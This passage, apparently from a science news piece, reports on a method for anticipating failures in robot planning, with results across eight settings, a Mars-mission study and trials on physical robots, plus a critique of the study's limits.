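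They tried the method in eight settings, including a lunar habitat, house cleaning and two situations based on films. After five rounds in each, they took possible failures from outside documents and made 50 planning tasks per setting. A standard planning program found a safe plan for 350 of the 400 tasks, or 87.5 percent. The success rate ranged from 64 percent for protecting people from a nuclear missile to 100 percent for household repairs.

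Taking the failures from outside documents was a good choice because it meant the team was not just testing the model on the team's own ideas. But the planning program received the failures as part of its starting information, so the tasks tested whether the model contained a suitable response to a failure, not whether a robot would notice the failure. The team also did not compare the results with those of people working alone for the same length of time, so the results do not show how much the software contributed.

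In a longer experiment on a Mars mission, the team completed ten rounds. Each part of a round improved planning, but the gains levelled off at about the sixth round, when the suggestions began to repeat. The repetition shows that the participants had run out of ideas, but they may still have missed some hazards. Sheetz and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not solve the problem of unknown hazards, and they plan to recruit independent experts, who might well think of different ones.

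They also used what they had learned to train two real robots to choose a safe response. In a mock lunar habitat, one robot stopped work when a person playing an astronaut entered its workspace, and asked for help when a sample fell out of reach. It responded correctly in all seven trials. A humanoid robot in a mock household succeeded in three out of five. In the other two, the lighting changed how colours looked to its camera, so it failed to detect hazards on its list that it identified by colour.
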